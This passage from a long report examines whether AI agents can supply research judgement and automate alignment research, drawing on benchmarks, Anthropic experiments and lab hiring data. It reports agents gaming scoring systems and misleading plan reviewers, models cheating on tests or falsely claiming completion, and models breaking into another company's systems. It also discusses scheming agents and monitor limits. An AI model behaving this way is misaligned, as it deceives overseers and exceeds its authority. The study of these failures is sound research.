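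Hindsight distorts both percentages, because the judge had the result of the researcher's step but could only estimate the result of the model's. An untried suggestion looks good beside a known failure and risky beside a known success, so 64% is probably too high and 20% too low. To check this, Anthropic would have to pick moments at random and carry out both steps. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure, because both models were tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge.

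### Which experiments to run

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) runs the experiments that both AI models and human experts propose. The benchmark has eight problems from AI research, in areas such as choosing training data and training language models. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the result. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, with no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best expert attempt at each problem set the standard.

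The main measure is a compute multiplier. If a model needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the expert 40, its multiplier is 2. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03, while Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

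On problems of this size, an AI model can now apparently choose which experiments to skip at least as well as an expert.

But the multiplier measures how quickly a model reaches a given score. The quality of the final result, regardless of the time taken, has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months. The problems also have a clear score, usually available within ten minutes, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison also puts the model at a disadvantage, because the experts had been able to see their scores.

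Jaffe and Sherburn had another model check 540 of the submissions for new ideas. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. The successful attempts mostly combined published methods. Doing well with forty hours on one chip evidently doesn't require inventing new methods, so the benchmark can't show whether models or experts would be better at it.

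### Predicting results

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could read descriptions of two ideas from published papers, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its rules, and predict which did better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

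Published papers usually report that a new method beat the old ones, so a model might do well just by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer.

Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. Tossing a coin for each answer would score 25%, because Wen and colleagues asked about each pair of ideas twice, swapping the order, and counted an answer only if the model was right both times. Their description of untrained models as no better than random guessing therefore understates the models' performance. The untrained model probably knew something already, and part of the gain from training may have come from learning to ignore the order.

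Twenty-five specialists in language research also judged 45 pairs of research ideas, with five specialists assigned to each pair. Their majority view was right on 22 pairs, and the trained system was right on 29. A difference of seven pairs is weak evidence that the system is better, and the specialists spent only about nine minutes on each pair. Their score of about half is stronger evidence that this kind of prediction is hard even for experts. In another test, the system got 21 of 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

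A follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), finds that small models with this kind of training do at least as well as frontier models. It takes its results from public leaderboards, which contain errors, and doesn't test whether the predictions help anyone choose better projects.

Predicting an exact score is harder than picking a winner. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their benchmark. The simplest method is to assume that each experiment will score the same as the previous one. The best models' error is about halfway between that method's error and the unavoidable error from random variation.

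### What to distrust and when to stop

Models seem weaker at deciding which results to believe. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the best experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. If identical runs differ by a point, the model may spend hours building on a half-point gain that came from chance.

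Fable 5.1 also tended to put several training runs into one experiment and rarely cancelled a run for any reason other than a bug. The experts usually changed one thing at a time, which made it easier to see that an idea was failing and drop it.

These habits may be easy to change. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for experiment results. It often began to write down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. It also needed less chip time to reach the same scores, though this could be due to chance. Anthropic's shopkeeper also improved when people required it to check prices before answering. A laboratory could require its agents to repeat every surprising result.

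A model also has to recognise when somebody else's plan is unsound. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 research proposals rebuilt from papers submitted to ICLR and labelled with human reviewers' soundness scores. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) reports that the models were strongly biased towards approval, and a model that approves nearly everything is of little use for choosing projects.

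### Choosing a problem

In most of these tests a person supplied the problem, but Kanke gave agents more freedom. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received seven recent papers on language processing and their code. For each paper, the models proposed five small experiments that might open up further research, estimated the chance that each would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five. Another agent then tried to run every experiment, so even those ranked last had results.

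The agents proposed 415 experiments, and AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. Most were unambitious. About 44% matched lists of obvious follow-up experiments that models had written after reading only the paper, and 5% opened a new direction.

The agents ranked their own proposals at best slightly better than chance. Their first choice was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but choosing whichever experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well. The agents' forecasts were more accurate than a simple base rate. A fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the proposals was about as accurate as the agents, so their own literature searches had not measurably helped.

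These results may underestimate the agents, which had little reason to rank the five experiments carefully because all five would run anyway. Models did all the rating, and no people attempted the same task, so we can't say that human researchers would have been more original. Many of them would probably also start with the obvious follow-up.

Kanke found that on one paper, the four larger models, working both alone and in teams, put the same check first in all eight attempts. Eight researchers with different training would probably disagree more. A laboratory that replaced them with eight agents might therefore explore far fewer directions, even if each agent were as good as a person.

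*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the work of whole research communities in four areas, including code generation. The AI proposals fell well short, mainly because they lacked the concrete approaches that researchers went on to pursue. The models were better at finding the general directions.

This standard could penalise an AI for a good idea that everyone else missed, but most of the unusual ideas were apparently unusual because they were bad. Experts also reviewed the proposals without knowing which came from AI, and gave the lowest marks to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper.

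Kanke cites a METR assessment of agents inside four frontier laboratories, which found no sign that in early 2026 agents at any of them were deciding what to study or how to spend money.

### Citations and reviewers' preferences

Training a model to choose problems requires some measure of a good choice. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations. They made about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one with many more citations than the other, and trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Their best model was right 83% of the time, up from 70% before training. It also did well on papers from 2025, after the period its training data covered. When given two ICLR submissions, it picked the one with the higher review scores 88.5% of the time.

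*TastyBench*, by contrast, finds that models are poor at predicting how fast papers gather citations. The tests may differ in difficulty, since Tong and colleagues used only pairs with a large gap. *TastyBench* also suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of taste.

They are probably right, because citations measure attention. A widely used dataset can collect thousands of citations despite being full of errors, and a laboratory's most valuable discovery may have none because the company kept it secret. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) objects that citations take years to arrive and depend on the journal's prestige. It instead trains models on journals' publication decisions. That avoids the delay, but those decisions also reflect editors' preferences.

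Tong and colleagues then trained a second model to propose ideas that the first would rate highly. Three other AI models preferred its ideas over the untrained version's about 80% of the time. Nobody tried any of the ideas, though, and opinions before an experiment can be misleading. Kanke describes an earlier pair of studies in which experts rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than ideas from human researchers. When researchers carried the ideas out, the AI's advantage disappeared.

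*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) directly measures agreement with experienced researchers, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on their scores, and the benchmark uses only choices they felt strongly about. Even so, the paper estimates human agreement at only 77%. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time. A commenter on the paper doubted that the set-up provided enough resources for a considered opinion.

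This test counts a model as wrong whenever it disagrees with the researchers, even if the project it preferred would have worked better. Agreement is a reasonable target for a laboratory that wants to reproduce its researchers' judgement, but the laboratory has to run the projects to find out whether a model's judgement is better than theirs.

Researchers' tastes also differ. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare proposals, and some had opposite preferences about the same pair. One might value a new concept while another might value wide applicability. Given 15 comparisons from each researcher, the paper's system could reproduce some of these differences.

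So a laboratory may need surprisingly little data to predict which proposals a particular researcher would like. Predicting her preferences falls well short of replacing her, because the star researchers whose deaths economists studied seem to have mattered to their collaborators as a source of ideas, and a system that ranks other people's proposals does not provide any.

### Who decides in coding sessions

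Even when tests show that a model can make good decisions, users may not let it make them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the important decisions and worked out who had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

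Counting decisions gives a better idea of who plans than OpenAI's figures for planning as a share of its agents' output. But the 70% doesn't measure how well Claude could plan, because someone who wants a program has to say what it is for, however good the agent's judgement is.

Knowing the subject still helped users succeed. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user achieved the goal and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users at the intermediate level or above. In sessions where something went wrong, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. These comparisons are between sessions with similar kinds of work and similar estimated value.

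Expertise here means understanding the task rather than knowing how to code. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can state exactly which rules a script must enforce and notice when it breaks one. This fits the view that AI is taking over execution faster than judgement.

However, most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate, and experts did only a little better than intermediates. If the same is true in an AI laboratory, a competent researcher may get nearly as much out of an agent as a brilliant one. But the sessions covered many kinds of work, most of it presumably less demanding than frontier research.

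Part of the link between expertise and success may also come from how they were measured. The model rated both from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went smoothly for other reasons could have made its user look more expert.

### Whether AI can learn judgement

Anthropic argues that research taste may be "just another AI capability", which models lack at first and later acquire, as they did the ability to explain why a joke is funny. This precedent is encouraging but selective, because it includes only skills that AI did acquire. Other weaknesses have persisted. For example, an agent running a shop was still forgetting its own policies in August 2026.

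The tests support this view better. Wen and colleagues raised a model's accuracy from 52% to 77% with modest training, and on TasteVal models went from far below the experts to about their level or above in three years. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that laboratories may not yet be training models directly for this skill. If so, progress could become even faster.

Laboratories also have plenty of material in their logs of which experiments staff ran, what happened and what they tried next. Laboratories can also produce more. Ten thousand attempts at problems like those in TasteVal would be more practice than any researcher could get in a lifetime. At $282 each, they would cost about $2.8 million, which is little for a company that trains frontier models.

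A personal blog post, *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, sets out a view its author used to hold, that AI will not master research taste soon. On that view, the internet contains few examples of decisions that require taste, no automatic test can grade them, and people develop the necessary intuitions through long immersion in a community. These intuitions are close to what Collins called collective tacit knowledge. A log may record that a team dropped a method but not the conversation in which someone explained why it would never work.

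Feedback on the biggest decisions is also slow and hard to interpret. Fan and colleagues point out that most useful evidence about a research direction appears only after somebody has pursued it. If a laboratory trains four major models a year, and each depends on a hundred important choices, it can infer very little from the four overall results about which of the 400 choices were right.

A model that learns by imitating past choices may also learn past fashions. In 2016, a model trained to predict citations would have learned that good language research used recurrent networks. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared a year later and soon replaced recurrent networks. Training on the results of experiments avoids this problem, but only for experiments that a laboratory has the resources to run many times.

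Much therefore depends on whether judgement learned from small experiments carries over to large decisions, but there is little evidence on this. Tong and colleagues trained one model only on computer science papers, and its accuracy across all fields rose from 70% to 76%, with gains in mathematics and physics too. Its judgement transferred between subjects, but the test was still about citations. Nobody has tested whether a model that is good at choosing 40-hour experiments is also good at choosing a year-long research programme.

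Anthropic thinks this may not matter much. It argues that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic has an interest in this being true, but the experts' submissions to TasteVal are consistent with it, since none contained an invention. However, such small tasks can't show how much a laboratory's long-term progress depends on rare ideas.

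Few research jobs may remain even if AI never learns to make the largest decisions. Anthropic supposes that setting research directions is a single-digit percentage of the work. If 200 researchers spend 5% of their time on it, ten people working full-time could do all of it. Faster research would create more directions to choose between, so the laboratory might need more than ten people, but it could still need far fewer than 200.

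## Alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and how to check that they do. It may need more human judgement than other AI research because its most important results are hard to measure. A researcher trying to raise a model's maths scores finds out within days whether she has succeeded. One trying to make a model honest can count how often it lies in a test, but the model might pass and still lie when it has something to gain.

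Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, divide research tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, so experts agree on whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task doesn't, although people can judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as whether a photograph shows a bus. The hardest to hand over are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Alignment research includes tasks across this whole range:

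| Task | What would show that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| Writing the code for an honesty test | The code runs and does what the researcher specified. |
| Training a model to refuse harmful requests in disguise | The model refuses disguises that it never saw in training. |
| Deciding whether the honesty test really measures honesty | Experts can argue about it, but no experiment settles the question. |
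| Deciding whether a new model is safe to release | Possibly nothing, until after the release. |

In most fields, researchers eventually discover a mistake when later work built on it fails. Alignment researchers can't safely wait for such a failure, because it might involve a dangerous model that people are already using.

Agents are also the same kind of system as the models they would check. An agent could sabotage the research if it were secretly pursuing a goal of its own, which researchers call scheming. An agent without such a goal may still share the weaknesses of the model it tests, as Anthropic suspects happened with the two agents in its shop.

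### A weak model supervising a stronger one

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on a problem from the measurable end of this range. People may one day have to supervise models that are more capable than they are. To study this now, researchers let a weak model play the part of the people. It labels examples, a stronger model learns from the labels, and the researchers see how far the student surpasses its teacher. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success as the share of a performance gap that the student recovers:

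performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student would reach if it learned from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap.

The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap, which would be a score of 64.6% in this example. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97%, which would be a score of 79.4%. The agents worked a combined 800 hours over five days, and their AI use and computing power cost about $18,000.

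The people were at a disadvantage in some respects. They tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the people's code. Two people who work eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, a seventh of what the agents had. The agents could also submit an unlimited number of attempts for scoring. These differences might not matter to a laboratory, since an hour of an agent's work cost only $22.

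The agents' score still depended on several human contributions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company deliberately chose a problem that suits automation unusually well because it has a single objective measure of success. The researchers also picked the models, built the datasets and gave the agents nine different, vague starting points, one each. For example, they told one agent to use tools for examining a model's internal workings and another to change how much weight each training example gets. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered much less of the gap, a little under 70%. But giving agents more guidance, in the form of a fixed sequence of steps, made them do much worse.

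Wen and colleagues also had to catch the agents cheating. On a set of maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. Others worked out the hidden answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether their score went up. The researchers disqualified such entries, but they had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting the number of submissions worked only when the limit was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours.

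Success on small models did not fully carry over to large ones. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on coding, but the second-best made results on coding worse. The researchers then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The method treats the teacher's labels as unreliable and corrects them using the student's own predictions. Sonnet 4's score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. The gain was small because the student's predictions gave too weak a signal to correct the labels much. The researchers suspect that they elicited those predictions poorly, and they tested only one method on Sonnet 4.

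Anthropic suggests that a large volume of easily generated ideas might make up for a lack of research taste, which would move the bottleneck in alignment research from having ideas to evaluating them. The experiment supports this for problems where results can be scored. An agent that tries hundreds of ideas needs a way to tell which one worked, and nobody has one for the last two tasks in the table.

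### Ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, moved closer to the work that alignment staff do before a release. They gave agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce:

- agreeing with a user's false belief
- saying things the model knows to be untrue
- giving in to disguised harmful requests
- obeying instructions hidden in a document
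- making claims that a source doesn't support
- seeking power
- social bias
- revealing private information
- exploiting a flawed measure of a goal instead of pursuing the goal
- hiding uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small model, with about 30 minutes on one chip per attempt and up to 48 hours in total. Three to five benchmarks measured the failure. On each benchmark, a method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, as a share of that gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so they couldn't neglect any benchmark. A separate check rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

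The best methods also worked on a benchmark withheld from the agents, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. The usefulness of the result therefore depended on which benchmarks people chose.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours and had already published on at least one of the ten. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven.

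Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, every human proposal either failed to improve at least one benchmark or damaged the model's general abilities. A researcher allowed one trial run would have noticed this and might have fixed it. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, compared with about four human proposals per failure, so luck raised it more than the human figure. Researchers at the leading laboratories may also have better ideas than these 28 did, and more reason to work hard on them.

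The study also compared starting points, which is more informative about replacement. Thirty groups of agents started from one of the human proposals, thirty chose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. Four months earlier, human hints had helped a lot. The agents now ran on a newer model and began by surveying the literature, which may have given them the variety that people had supplied before. For failures that somebody has already defined and measured, a laboratory may no longer need an experienced researcher to suggest where to start.

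The agents did nearly as well on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, before that model had received most of its alignment training. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so a different one might show a wider gap.

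A monitoring system found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. The true rate may be higher, since the monitor ran on the same model as most of the agents and could report only cheating it recognised.

### The argument for delegation

The plan to automate alignment research predates the agents that now do some of it. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team introduced the weak-to-strong problem that Anthropic's agents later worked on. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike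 complained that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He moved to Anthropic and is one of the researchers behind the April experiment.

OpenAI's September 2026 statement on automating AI research in general also contains a reason for caution. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI said in the statement it had paused some training after discovering that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

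The first reason to delegate alignment research to AI agents is a shortage of people. Wen and colleagues say they have far more promising directions than researchers, and that well-specified problems take time away from the vaguer ones that most need human judgement. Alignment will also fall further behind if agents speed up the rest of AI research while people do alignment research by hand. Finally, checking an idea can be much quicker than coming up with it. The researchers spent far less time understanding the agents' methods than they would have needed to devise them.

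People could then hand over the harder work in stages. In the version Bowkis and colleagues describe, a laboratory first confirms that its current agents aren't scheming. Those agents help people test the next generation, which is only slightly more capable. If the evidence is good enough, the new agents join the work and help test the generation after that. People do less of the work at each stage.

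In a 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that automating alignment research has a real chance of success, but that it could fail mainly because people can't tell good research from bad or because scheming agents sabotage it. He is more hopeful about experimental work than about conceptual work, such as deciding what it would mean for a model to be trustworthy, because experiments are easier to evaluate. He suggests automating the experiments first and using them to get better at judging conceptual work. For example, agents could run thousands of tests of when a habit that a model learns on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't.

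### Work that looks right

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, is a prominent critic of this approach. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) and earlier essays, he argues that it can fail even if no AI sabotages anything. Laboratories train agents to produce work that people approve of, and on questions that nobody understands well, some of that work will be wrong in ways that reviewers don't notice. The laboratory then builds a far more powerful system, believing that it has solved the problem. Extra agents don't help, because the laboratory has nobody who could recognise the right answer.

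Bowkis and colleagues make a similar case in more detail, arguing that people would miss more errors in research done by AI than in research done by humans. Training agents for approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch. Agents also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Agents produce so much work that reviewers will rush, and later arguments may be too complicated for any person to follow.

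Current AI models often make crude errors. In developers' evaluations using impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Subtler errors take an expert to catch. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the reviewer who spotted an agent's "proof by example" had spent months on the same question. A laboratory won't always have a reviewer with that experience.

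A safety assessment can also be wrong even if every study behind it is right. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is an even chance that its new model is scheming. Ten studies then give reassuring results, each of which is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the studies are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 1,024 to 1, a risk of about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same assumption about how models work, they may provide no more evidence than one study, which would leave the risk at 33%. Agents that share their training are especially likely to share assumptions. Chen and colleagues saw something similar on a smaller scale, when 98% of the agents' methods for one of the ten failures were versions of the same idea.

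One reply is that people make these mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, in a luminiferous ether that carried light. AI research is most usefully compared with the human research a laboratory would otherwise rely on. Nobody seems to have measured how often reviewers miss errors in each, though it could be done. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team hide errors in papers while another team, helped by agents, tries to find them. They also suggest giving agents the notes and code from completed research projects and comparing how well agents and people continue the work.

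Another reply is that people don't have to judge a whole argument at once. In a method called debate, two agents argue over a claim until they reach a single point that the claim depends on, and a person judges only that point. But that point may itself have no clear answer, such as how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a large one. Existing methods of this kind also lack a good way to combine many uncertain judgements that depend on one another, as the ten studies in the example require.

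Carlsmith's reply seems the strongest, because it accepts that people can't yet evaluate the hardest work and tries to change that. Its weakness is that somebody has to judge when the checkable experiments have taught people enough, and that judgement can't be scored either. Wentworth's objection is weak against handing over the ten failures, where a hidden benchmark can expose a bad method, but much stronger against letting agents decide that the next model is safe.

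The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers the alignment problem under full recursive self-improvement "something we are least certain about", and fears that rare faults could compound from one model to the next. The company says it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development so that alignment research can keep up. If human review limits the work, a slower pace would help more than extra AI agents.

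### Computing power for safety

Anthropic reported that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research in a sample week in July 2026, and 12% of the computing power for research that AI carried out itself, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead describes the 12% as the share of all research computing that went to AI-driven work. Bloomberg's account, by Ghaffary, is closer to Reuters', with safety's share ranging from 6 to 12% depending on the type of research.

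If Reuters is right, Anthropic's agents use twice as large a share of their computing power for safety as the company does across all its research. Anthropic evidently isn't reserving safety research for people. This fits the two experiments, in which agents accomplished a lot using small models and short training runs.

The figures come from Anthropic and cover a single week. They may understate the safety effort, because Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. 凤凰网 also reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training frontier models, so the share doesn't measure the total effort. For example, a researcher may spend a month working out whether an honesty test measures honesty and use very little computing power. The 6% also can't be compared directly with the 20% that OpenAI promised Superalignment,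 which was a share of all the computing power the company had secured.

### What people would still do

In both of Anthropic's experiments, people set the question. Anthropic says setting the direction was the only meaningful human role in the first experiment, but that role included building a test that was hard for the agents to cheat on. Chen and colleagues expect people to choose or build the benchmarks, agents to search for methods, and people to refine the best methods. Designing benchmarks could keep many researchers busy, since new models will fail in ways that nobody has measured yet. Agents may take over some of this work too, as Chen and colleagues want to build a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a full evaluation.

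Somebody also has to accept the evidence. Reading the 1,601 methods in the second experiment would take a person 40 working weeks at one hour each. The agents therefore had to write a short paper on each method, so that a person could read the ones that mattered. They had to write it before they saw the method's results, so that they couldn't invent a justification afterwards. Bowkis and colleagues compare the later human role to that of a funding body, which judges what researchers send it and decides where the money goes next. People can perform this role badly even when AI isn't the cause, as METR showed in its review of Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6.

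METR could say so because it was outside the company. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and they would verify its safety practices and report incidents. These are new jobs for people, though not on the laboratory's staff.

The last role is taking responsibility for the decision to release a model. A person will probably keep this role however capable agents become, because an agent can't lose its career or answer to a court. But a laboratory could fill it with one executive who approves whatever the agents recommend. Her approval protects the public only if she can refuse, and to know when to refuse, she needs colleagues who still understand the research well enough to find mistakes.

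## Hiring, pay and forecasts

A laboratory's payroll is better evidence than its announcements of what it expects from its agents, because hiring costs money. Anthropic grew more than fivefold, from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The figures come from the document that Anthropic filed in October before offering shares to the public. When this growth began, Claude wrote very little of the company's code. By September it wrote more than 90%, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

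### Who the laboratories are hiring

OpenAI is growing too. In March 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that the company planned to expand from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year. Reuters could not verify the report. Most of the new staff would work in product development, engineering, research and sales, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount in 2026*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* adds that the company wanted specialists to help businesses use its tools. Google and Meta publish staff numbers only for the whole company, which reveal little about their AI laboratories.

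A laboratory can grow fast while cutting research staff, for example by hiring 3,000 salespeople and letting 200 research engineers go. Job advertisements give some idea of the mix of roles. On 21 August OpenAI had 749 open posts in 33 teams, according to FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), a page from a company that sells job alerts. Of the ten posts open longest, eight were for engineers and two were for safety and alignment researchers. When an advertisement stays up for three years, the company may not have found anyone good enough, or it may be using a standing notice to hire someone every month. Either way, OpenAI was still looking for software engineers a few weeks before it announced its automated research intern.

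Anthropic tells investors that Claude lets it manage with fewer people than it would otherwise need. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024. If headcount had grown at the same rate, the company would employ about 80,000 people, 75,000 more than it does. But when a customer doubles her use of Claude, Anthropic needs more chips and hardly any more staff, so the difference should not be counted as workers whom AI replaced.

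In the third quarter, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Anthropic's earlier figure of eight times was for the typical engineer in the second quarter, and a few people who run many agents could raise the average considerably. Even so, if writing code had been what limited Anthropic, it could have built far more with its existing engineers. It kept hiring, so either it has a nearly endless supply of worthwhile projects or it needs people for something other than writing code.

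Anthropic is also spending more on AI labour. Rai reports that in April the value of the company's own use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, passed its monthly spending on personnel for the first time. Between January and September that value rose more than 250-fold. The comparison overstates spending on Claude relative to staff, because serving the model presumably costs Anthropic less than customers pay, and the personnel figure leaves out pay in shares. Shares accounted for $1.9 billion of the rise in personnel costs in the first half of 2026 and cash for only $510 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

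Over the same six months, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on personnel, so computing and infrastructure made up 74% of the combined spending. This resembles the capital share that GovAI wants laboratories to publish, but it includes spending on chips that serve customers. The share for research alone might be very different.

Anthropic can afford both AI agents and the workers they might replace, whereas a company automating a job usually has to choose. It had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He reads the filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A company in that position will hire anyone who might speed up the plan, even if it expects to need them for only two years. So although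 Anthropic's growing staff is good evidence that agents can't yet do everything, it doesn't help much in predicting whether they will be able to by 2029.

### What researchers are paid

In 2025 Meta began offering very large sums to researchers at other laboratories. Most of the figures are claims or leaks. In June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though he had an interest in making a rival look desperate. The Wall Street Journal later reported that one offer, to the researcher Andrew Tulloch, could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed that description.

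Anthropic's filing gives firmer figures, but only for the whole company. Dividing its personnel costs for the first half of 2026 by its later headcount of 5,300 gives almost $600,000 per employee for those six months. Anthropic had fewer employees during that period, so the true average was higher. That average covers every job from recruiting to research, and the best-known researchers presumably cost several times as much.

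Larger sums in the filing are weaker evidence of what the company thinks its staff are worth. According to International Business Times UK, outstanding stock options had a paper value of $98 billion at the end of June. Holders could buy shares for $2.89 on average, and in April Anthropic had bought back shares from current and former employees, among others, at almost $26. An early employee may be very rich because investors came to value the company more highly, whatever she has done since. Anthropic also had yet to record $23.7 billion of expense for restricted stock, which it expects to spread over about two years on average. That figure is a better guide to what it has agreed to pay for future work.

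High pay for AI researchers would make sense even if their employers expected to replace them soon, so it doesn't necessarily show that they are irreplaceable. Anthropic spends about $18 billion a year on computing. A researcher who finds a way to get 1% more out of it is worth about $180 million a year, so an offer of $100 million could pay for itself in seven months. If agents learn to find the same improvement a year later, the laboratory has still made a profit and spent a year ahead of its competitors.

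The length of a contract might help to tell these readings apart, but long contracts are ambiguous too. A laboratory that expects to automate research by 2028 has little reason to promise a researcher shares in 2031, unless it mainly wants to stop her from working for someone else. Rivals do try to hire such people. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by June 2026 OpenAI had recruited a prominent researcher who had led Meta's Superintelligence Labs.

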